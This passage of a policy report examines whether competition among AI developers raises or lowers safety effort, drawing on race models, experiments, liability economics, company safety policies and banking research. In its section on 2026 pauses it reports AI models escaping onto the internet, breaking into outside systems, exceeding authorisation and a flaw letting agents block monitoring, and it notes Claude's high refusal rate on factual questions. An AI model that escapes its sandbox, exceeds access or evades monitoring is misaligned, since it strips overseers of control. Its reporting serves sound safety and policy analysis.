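Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it does not close the gap.

Whatever the lag, pacing fails at a low effective hazard and survives above the upper cutoff. In between, it can last only if the lag is short enough. This version also assumes that the hazard itself never rises above the upper cutoff. With the numbers used above, the formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months at a hazard of 2.6 per cent a year and nearly four years at 3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real companies, but they show that secrecy matters most when pacing is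 only slightly better than racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each firm, such as METR, could shorten the lag. More information helps in their model because a firm that learns its rival has sped up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying. It mostly hurts in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, where a team has only one chance to act and cuts safety if it learns it is just behind. Transparency is probably useful when developers have some understanding to pace themselves, and possibly harmful otherwise.

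### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that the players work out their best choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually play. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

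Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, it earned 2, compared with 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

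Even when the maximum risk of setback was 90 per cent, a player could gain by choosing Unsafe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. Choosing Unsafe just once would instead win the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of setback, for an expected 99 units.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They preregistered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the data showed no clear difference. Players chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time in the 90 per cent group and 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent group. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64.0 per cent of the time. People's appetite for risk, which the researchers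 measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a round in which only the opponent had switched to Unsafe as after a round in which both had played Safe. This fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race if they expect a race.

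Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That association was barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

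The experiment could not test whether more rivalry leads to less safety, because every participant had one rival and the prize never varied. A setback also hurt only the winner, so the players had no shared disaster to avoid. The experiment is evidence that, in a short game for small stakes, ordinary people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but a board of directors might behave differently.

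Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) simulated races among language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They found that unsafe choices did not rise steadily as groups grew from three to five players, but these were small pilots in which the payoffs and prompts changed with group size. They tested only one model's ability to follow the game, and it often failed to do so.

### Number, gap and prize

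A competition authority using these models would need to consider separately how many firms are racing, how far ahead the leader is, and how much better it is to win than to lose. The table gives the winner's average safety in Armstrong and his co-authors' model when everyone knows everyone's capability and µ = 1.

| Teams | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
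|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |

Halving enmity, meaning how much a developer loses by coming second, improves safety in a five-team race about as much as removing three of the teams. A policy that halved enmity while adding three developers to a market of two would therefore leave safety about where it was, though someone who looked only at the number of developers would expect it to reduce safety.

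The gap between the top two firms can change independently of the number of firms. Suppose three firms have capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, with e = 1, so that the leader's safety is 0.1. If the top two merge and the merged firm is no stronger than 0.8, its lead and its safety both rise to 0.4. If the bottom two merge instead and reach 0.78 by pooling their staff and chips, the leader's lead and safety both fall to 0.02. Both mergers reduce the number of firms from three to two, but AI Impacts' argument for mergers, that a clear leader can take its time, supports only the first and is a reason to oppose the second.

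A new entrant can also lower safety, raise it or leave it unchanged. One with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, and one with 0.79 reduces the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.01. One with 0.95 becomes the new leader, with a lead of 0.15, and takes slightly more care than the old leader. More teams lower safety on average because random entrants tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams, but an authority deciding a particular case would have some information about how capable the entrant is.

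Enmity depends partly on the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away a share τ, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d ranges from 0, if the firms value money going to the chosen causes as much as winning it themselves, to 1, if they value it no more than a disaster. With τ = 0.5 and d = 0.4, e falls from 1 to 0.625, and average safety with five teams rises from 17 to 27 per cent, although the number of teams and their capabilities stay the same. The weak point, as Bova and colleagues recognise, is that a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

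Safety also depends on what firms earn during the race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When a huge prize is close and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent, although developers as a group would be better off with safety at any risk above 33 per cent. When the prize is so distant that ordinary revenue outweighs it, safe strategies take over at much lower risks. They report that these results also hold for races with more than two teams. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which is likely to understate the case for safety if outsiders are harmed.

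Competition policy affects the number of developers, the gap between them, and how much a developer loses by coming second. Blocking a merger between the two leading developers keeps the number up and the gap narrow, and both reduce safety in the one-winner model. Forcing a dominant firm to share data, as the court did with Google's search data, can narrow the gap without adding a developer. Making it easier for customers to switch has the opposite effect on safety, because a developer that comes second can win them back, so it loses less by waiting another month.

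But competition can also make the final prize matter more relative to ordinary revenue. If price cuts wipe out the profit on today's models while investors still believe that the first company to build AGI will own the market permanently, ordinary revenue gives developers less reason to be patient. In Han and his co-authors' terms, the income from each round falls but the final prize does not. Competition policy would help safety most by preventing any lead from becoming permanent and convincing developers that this will hold. The OECD's finding that a lead in quality lasts only a few months suggests that leads are temporary in the present market, but it may not reassure a developer who thinks AGI will be different.

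Fudenberg and Koh's results are also hard to apply to a race among more than two firms, because their model has only two. A third firm might join the pacing, or it might keep racing from behind. If it were a year behind at racing speed, the other two could hold the frontier still for at most a year by pausing completely. A third firm also makes it harder to punish only the firm that breaks away. In the two-firm model, the other firm can respond by racing, which hurts only the firm that broke away. If a third firm were still pacing, that response would hurt it too, and it might then start racing.

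None of these papers estimates enmity, the hazard or the importance of skill from data on AI companies. They all assume that taking more care slows development, and they leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product. They make it plausible that rivalry lowers safety when a decisive prize is near and the leaders are close together, but they give no general reason to expect four developers to be safer than five.

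## How rivalry can raise spending on safety: buyers, liability and reputation

The race models leave out customers. In most industries, a company that sells a dangerous product risks losing business to a safer competitor, and the same could happen in AI. A bank that rents a model cares whether the model leaks account details or invents a refund policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

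### Safety as part of what buyers pay for

Suppose subscribers expect a chatbot's mistakes to cost them $5 a month each, and the developer can cut that to $2 by spending another $1 a month per subscriber. Subscribers will then pay $3 more, so the change is worth making, whether the developer is a monopolist or has ten competitors. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) describes this as the traditional result in law and economics: every firm chooses the level of safety that minimizes the total cost of precautions and expected harm, whatever its market looks like. If that were true of AI, competition authorities and safety regulators could make their decisions separately.

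So the idea that a monopolist skimps on safety because its customers have nowhere to go needs a further assumption. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, supplied one, which is that a monopolist can learn from its prices what its least committed customers will pay, but not how much its other customers value quality.

For example, a monopolist sells one model at one price and spends $8 serving each customer. Its 60 careful customers would each pay up to $22, and its 40 casual ones up to $20. It charges $20 and makes a profit of $1,200. A new safeguard would cost $3 per customer, or $300 in total, and be worth $8 to each careful customer and $1 to each casual one, or $520 in total. But the monopolist could charge only $21 without losing the casual customers, which would reduce its profit to $1,000. If it charged $30 and served only the careful customers, its profit would be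 $1,140. It therefore leaves the safeguard out. A competitor with the same costs could add it, charge $25 and win all 60 careful customers.

### Visible safety, harm to the buyer and easy switching

A competitor can win customers by offering a safer product only if they can tell that it is safer, would bear the harm from an unsafe product themselves, and can switch easily. If the harm would fall on other people, liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, can give the developer a reason to invest in safety.

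Daughety and Reinganum point out that, without liability, a firm would spend nothing on safety that its customers cannot observe. Buyers often know something about an industry but little about each firm in it. Baniak, Guse and Grajzl (2014), in *Producer Liability and Competition Policy*, model firms that share a reputation in this way and find that their incentive to take precautions depends on market structure. If one of five equal firms halves its accident rate, the industry's average falls by only a tenth, and its four competitors share the improvement in reputation. Having fewer firms would reduce this problem, but so would publishing reliable test results for each firm.

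Competition can also weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. In the $20 example, the monopolist loses $12 a month when a customer leaves. If competitors had pushed the price down to $10, it would lose only $2. In *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, Chen and Hua (2015) find that closer competition lowers the value of a reputation for this reason, so society needs more liability to compensate. Liability also helps reputation work. In *Product Liability versus Reputation*, Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2010) argue that customers and firms both bear costs when customers punish a firm, and that the law can reduce those costs.

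*Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models firms that first invest in safety and then decide how much to produce. In this model, adding firms always lowers each firm's safety effort. Making the products more alike lowers it at first but then raises it, because a safer firm takes more sales from its competitors when customers see the products as close substitutes. Firms may then spend more on safety than is best for society, because taking a sale from a competitor benefits the firm but not society.

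### A model provider and its competing clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies similar economics to an AI supply chain. One provider rents its language model to several competing clients, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. They act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect for training its model.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over an access fee.
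3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to sell.

An accident, such as wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, costs the client money through penalties or a damaged reputation. The client's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the client's own safety data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data. The number b sets the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, β sets how quickly they fall, and a covers all the other costs.

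Each client adds data until one more example would cost more than it saved, so it collects only what the provider hasn't already supplied. Extra safety work by the provider therefore saves the client money but doesn't make the client's chatbot safer, unless the provider supplies more data than the client would have wanted in total.

Clients want more safety than would maximise the industry's profit because a safer chatbot takes customers from competitors. Suppose five clients sell moderately similar products, rated 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When one client gains a dollar of profit by making its chatbot safer, Tsoy's formulas imply that the other four lose 57 cents between them. The client ignores that loss, but if all five chose their safety spending together, they would take it into account and spend less.

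The table applies the formulas to markets of the same size but with different numbers of clients, where β = 1 and the provider supplies only part of the data. It indexes the amount of safety data behind each client's product to 100 for the market with two clients.

| Clients | Safety data each client's product gets | Amount that maximises industry profit | Amount that maximises profit plus consumers' gains |
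|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Competition keeps safety above the level in the third column, and the gap widens as clients are added. But adding clients also makes each product less safe, because each client sells less and so gains less from reducing accidents. In this model, then, competition raises safety compared with a cartel of the same clients but lowers it compared with a market that has fewer clients. The last column leaves out harm to consumers that the firms do not pay for.

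The provider pays for its safety work first and earns the money back through fees, so it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the work costs $10 million and saves each of five clients $3 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it collects $7.5 million and does not do the work. The clients would save $15 million in total, so they would be better off paying the whole $10 million together, but each bargains alone. With eight clients, the provider would collect $12 million and do the work. Adding clients can therefore improve safety once there are enough of them for the provider's own work to set the standard.

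Tsoy finds that if clients are still adding safety data of their own, the provider always invests less than would maximise industry profit. If clients have stopped, the provider could invest too little or too much.

### Several providers

Competition authorities are more concerned with rivalry between model providers, which Tsoy discusses in an appendix. A client that can turn to another provider no longer has to choose between paying the fee and giving up AI, so it can bargain for a lower fee. The amount that everyone invests in safety stays the same, because the provider still receives the same share of each extra dollar that its safety work saves. It loses only part of the fee that it would have charged anyway.

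This result depends on how clients find their providers. In the simplest version, clients and providers are matched at random before anyone invests, so a provider cannot attract more clients by building a safer model. This assumption leaves out the main reason to expect competition between providers to improve safety. Tsoy also has to assume that switching is difficult, because otherwise providers would cut their fees until they earned nothing and left the market. The appendix gives stronger evidence that competition can lower fees without harming safety than that competition has no effect on safety.

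Open-weight models also strengthen clients' bargaining position. But a client that adopts one must do all the extra safety work itself, so its product will generally be less safe than one built on a provider's model.

Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. It excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that AI does not let one client drive the others out of business.

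### Weak safety rules in a supply chain

Setting a minimum level of safety for the finished product, to correct the provider's weak incentive, could make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how. In the paper's model, a generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it. Each can add safety, which raises the revenue they share, but the cost rises with the square of the amount added.

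In the simplest example, the generalist and the specialist split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, and the total reaches 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to deliver at least 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still earns a tiny profit, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. The generalist's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to 0.005.

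Stronger rules for both firms have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's payoff rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to promise this much work in advance, but without a rule the specialist would do less when its turn came. This could be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds that a minimum does not backfire. It changes nothing if it is below what clients already choose, and raises safety if it is higher. The results differ partly because the second firm reacts differently when the first does less. Tsoy's clients replace the missing data even without a rule. Laufer and colleagues' specialist, without a rule, adds 0.25 whatever the generalist has done, so a generalist that cuts back suffers from a worse product. The minimum protects the generalist from that loss. Which model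 is more realistic depends on whether a client can repair a poorly trained AI system, which is probably easier for bad travel advice than for dangerous knowledge of chemistry.

### Wrong advice to a client's customers

A travel agency whose chatbot misstates a cancellation policy may have to compensate customers and may lose them. The agency can test competing models on old enquiries before it signs a contract, and can keep counting errors afterwards. If it can also switch providers within a few weeks, the conditions for competition to improve safety are roughly in place. A merger that left the agency with only one provider would remove its strongest leverage, the threat to switch.

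This works even if liability falls on clients rather than the provider. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from clients to the provider does not change anyone's safety spending, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. The agency's customers are less well protected if they cannot see the errors, because someone who never learns that the chatbot wrongly denied them a refund will not complain or leave.

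### An attack on strangers

If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the loss even if it never bought anything from the developer. Buyers can refuse to pay for a product that might harm them, but Daughety and Reinganum point out that strangers have no such way to make the firm bear the cost. Ordinary customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, because those that block criminals will sometimes block legitimate requests too. Competition for those customers could therefore make the hospital less safe.

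Liability could correct this. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost its victims $100 million, and a $4 million safeguard would prevent it. The safeguard is worth $10 million to the public. If victims recover their losses in only one case in five, the safeguard saves the developer only $2 million, so the developer leaves it out. It would pay for itself only if victims recovered in at least two cases in five, or one in two if it also drove $1 million of business to a less strict competitor.

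Such a case is hard to win. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an analysis of liability for crimes involving AI agents, developers may owe a duty of care to people other than their customers. But a court may find that the developer could not have foreseen what an autonomous agent did, or that a user who got around the safeguards was the real cause of the harm. The developer might have to prove who that user was and that its safeguards were good enough, which would at least give it a reason to maintain them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that liability works only if someone can trace the harm to an actor, so agents need to record their decisions and actions.

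Insurers could help, because an insurer that expects to pay for an attack has a reason to inspect its client's safeguards beforehand. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that the reach of such private regulation depends on how much liability the law imposes. An insurer has little reason to worry about damage for which no one can sue its client.

### A loss of control

If people lost control of a very capable AI system, the disaster could harm everyone, including customers who had bought from a more careful developer. Suppose that switching to a more careful developer lowers the chance of disaster by one in ten billion, and that each person would give up $1 million to avoid the disaster. The switch is worth $800,000 to the world's eight billion people combined but only a hundredth of a cent to the customer, so few customers would pay even a dollar more for it.

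Liability is also weak here. A developer worth $2 trillion that caused $100 trillion of damage could pay for only 2 per cent of it, and there might be no court left to order the payment. Reputation matters only if customers survive to buy elsewhere, and they might not survive even one accident. Near misses could still frighten buyers and investors, but competitors might share the blame, as in Baniak and colleagues' model.

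*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: firms' impatience for profit, the harm to others that they ignore, and the contest between them. Merging the firms would remove only the contest. The other two would still require rules on testing and release, whether there was one developer or ten.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 per cent or more if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something equally serious. With cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that the experts do not expect the market to supply even cost-effective precautions.

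Whether competition helps safety therefore depends on the risk in question. A merger between two leading developers could make customer-service chatbots less reliable, leave hospitals about as exposed to criminals as before, and slow a race towards systems that nobody can control. If an authority blocked the merger to protect chatbot buyers, it could succeed and still increase the danger to everyone else.

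## Evidence from AI laboratories and from banking

No one appears to have measured whether competition makes AI developers spend more or less on safety. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the trade-off between speed and safety but has only limited evidence on voluntary measures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, estimates how much each obstacle to slowing down matters, but its estimates come from a calibrated model with inputs chosen to resemble the industry, not from records of what companies spent.

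The remaining evidence is the companies' documents and behaviour, which is weaker because a company may publish only some of its reasons for a decision. It helps to ask whether each reason would still apply if the company had no competitors.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's outside assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company did not lower any existing safeguards, so the change concerns how it would handle future models.

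Competition was one of Anthropic's stated reasons. In its July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It concedes that this has not happened yet. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

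Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, that means a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

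Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation in which the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that is much weaker than a promise.

Anthropic also had reasons that would apply to a monopolist. Its post announcing the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), said that the company's tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable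 state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

A third reason, the political climate, is harder to classify. Anthropic complained that governments had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, which partly reflects rivalry between countries. The company was also nine months away from listing its shares, and investors might dislike a promise that could stop it from releasing products, but this explanation is speculative because none of these documents connects the listing to the change.

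The same policy offers some evidence of a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A company gives up little by copying a framework, however, and Anthropic's own experience suggests that promises requiring greater sacrifices are the hardest to keep.

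### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

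The condition about overall risk may be weaker than it looks. Once a careless developer has released a model that helps attackers, a second such model may add little to the danger, although two suppliers would be harder to shut off than one. OpenAI could then lower its requirements and still meet the condition.

The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced using it. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's post about the changes describes stricter safeguards and does not mention the clause.

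Less testing would be a better sign of a race to the bottom. When the clause appeared, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure from competitors could explain the shorter reviews, but so could faster, automated tests.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026, even though it was competing hard with Anthropic for customers and investors. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Its own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

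On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It also said that new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is one of the few published figures for the cost of a safeguard, though it covers only monitoring and comes from the company itself.

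In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 dates this to 20 September in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

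During that pause OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Customers would dislike those faults too, so the market may have rewarded safety here. But Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up too easily on difficult tasks, so a company worried only about losing customers might have released Astra.

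Security incidents explain the pauses better than market structure does. In July, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said it had put its commitment to slow down "into action" after that incident, although it also told reporters the breach was not the only reason for its new measures. The September pause followed a second escape.

Government pressure may have contributed to the delay. The FTC was investigating OpenAI, and the company had just disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two federal agencies. Several AI companies were also due to meet Donald Trump the day after the GPT-6.1 announcement. But Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, so the White House probably did not demand the delay. Investors could have pushed for or against it, because OpenAI was raising money that autumn and either another breach or a long delay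 would have made it look bad.

Anthropic also slowed down. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. It had disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, so this pause also followed an incident. Because both companies slowed down in the same summer, each probably fell less far behind than it would have by slowing down alone, though nothing suggests that they coordinated.

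These pauses show that a developer can slow down despite competition, though competition may still have an effect. The pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, which is short compared with the months that separated the leading companies, and OpenAI resumed some work during the August pause. Without competitors, it might have stopped for longer.

A pause also does not prove that the safeguards were adequate afterwards. In October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). One could have let AI agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

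OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and that its new requirements slow its releases. If OpenAI keeps these requirements after a competitor takes the lead, that will be better evidence of restraint than a pause straight after an embarrassing accident.

### Testing a rival's models

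In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. According to Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than Claude did, while its o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

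Rivalry may have made these tests more useful, because each company had a reason to look for faults that the other had missed. But it also limited their cooperation. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer for allegedly breaking its terms of service, while saying it would still allow access for safety tests. The joint tests covered models already on sale, so neither company had to delay a release.

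In September 2026, as part of Amodei's pacing proposal, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Rivalry may have pushed the companies towards better oversight, but both had recently had serious incidents and wanted the confidence of investors and governments, so each had reasons to make such a promise anyway. Giving outsiders access would also be a bigger concession if it could lead to delays.

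### Bank charters and risk-taking

Economists have studied a similar question in banking for decades, with far more data. Under deposit insurance, a public fund repays customers if their bank fails. This gives banks a reason to make risky loans, because their owners keep the gains while the fund bears much of the loss.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why so many American banks failed in the 1980s when deposit insurance had existed since the 1930s. He argued that competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, its licence to operate. A bank loses its charter if it fails, so a charter that promises years of protected profits gives the bank a reason to avoid failure.

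Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn $6 million, or risky ones that have an 80 per cent chance of earning $10 million and otherwise ruin it. If its charter is worth $20 million, the safe loans are worth 6 + 20 = $26 million to the owners, and the risky ones 0.8 × (10 + 20) = $24 million. If competition cuts the charter's value to $5 million, the safe loans are worth $11 million and the risky ones $12 million, so the bank chooses the risky loans. In this example, the owners prefer the risky loans when the charter is worth less than $10 million.

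Keeley tested the idea on large American banking groups, using the market value of their assets relative to book value as a sign of market power. Groups with higher ratios held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. But a well-run bank might be more valuable and safer without market power, so the comparison does not prove that protection from competition made banks careful.

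Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, replied that Keeley's argument left out the borrowers. Banks with market power charge higher interest, which encourages borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a firm borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $120 or a risky one that returns $126 with a probability of 60 per cent and otherwise nothing. At 5 per cent interest, the safe project earns the firm $15 and the risky one $12.60 on average. At 15 per cent, the figures are $5 and $6.60, so the firm chooses the risky project. More competition between banks can therefore reduce defaults.

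*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) combines two effects of the lower loan rates that competition brings. Lower rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the interest banks collect on loans that are repaid, which banks use to help cover losses on the others. In the paper's model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can at first make failure less likely, but beyond some point it makes failure more likely.

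It is unclear from the data which effect is stronger. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship either way after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. That average could hide differences between countries. *Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2013) found that the link between competition and bank fragility varied by country and was stronger where deposit insurance was more generous. The banking evidence therefore gives no general reason to protect AI developers from competition, and the effect of competition may depend on who bears the losses when a firm fails.

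### Differences between banks and AI developers

A bank keeps its charter as long as it survives, even if other banks do better, so the prospect of future profits makes it more careful. In the race models, an AI developer wins the prize only by finishing first, so a more valuable prize may make it hurry. Steady profits from existing products could still make a developer more careful, as a charter does for a bank, and they have this effect in Han and colleagues' model.

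A reckless bank also usually collapses when its loans fail, but a developer might survive an attack that criminals carried out with its model. The value of the developer's business would therefore do less to discourage carelessness. Boyd and De Nicolò's argument has no close counterpart in AI either, because a developer does not depend on customers repaying it from risky projects.

Banking researchers can compare thousands of banks, many of which have failed, and can study laws that changed at different times in different places. AI researchers have only five leading American developers to compare, and none has caused a catastrophe so far. They cannot learn much from failure rates, so they would have to measure the developers' precautions instead.

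### The missing measurements

Developers probably already hold most of the necessary records. A researcher would want several years of figures for each company, from before and after major launches by its competitors.

| Measure | What would suggest a race to the bottom | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing per release | Less time after a competitor's launch | Faster tests or a less dangerous model |
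| Computing power spent on safety | A smaller share of the total | A large training run that increases the total |
| Safety staff | A smaller share of technical staff, or transfers to product teams | AI systems taking over safety work |
| Exceptions to safety procedures | More releases with unfinished tests | Stricter procedures that are harder to complete |

A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because testing may change across the whole industry at once. Suppose a competitor launches a coding model, and a developer that sells mostly to programmers then cuts its testing from 40 days to 28. If a developer with few such customers cuts its own from 40 to 36 over the same period, the best estimate of the launch's effect is the difference between the two cuts, which is eight days. That estimate would be too low if the second developer also felt some pressure from the launch, or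 if the first had begun cutting its testing earlier because it expected the launch.

The researcher would also need to know what the tests found. Eight fewer days of testing would matter far more if the company skipped the test that would have revealed a dangerous ability than if it had already finished its important tests. Outside evaluators with permanent access could record this as it happened. The FTC could order companies to hand over past records, as it did for their cloud partnerships in 2024. The records would have to go back well before July 2026, because otherwise the response to the Hugging Face attack could hide the effect of any competitor's launch.

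## When rivals may agree on safety under competition law

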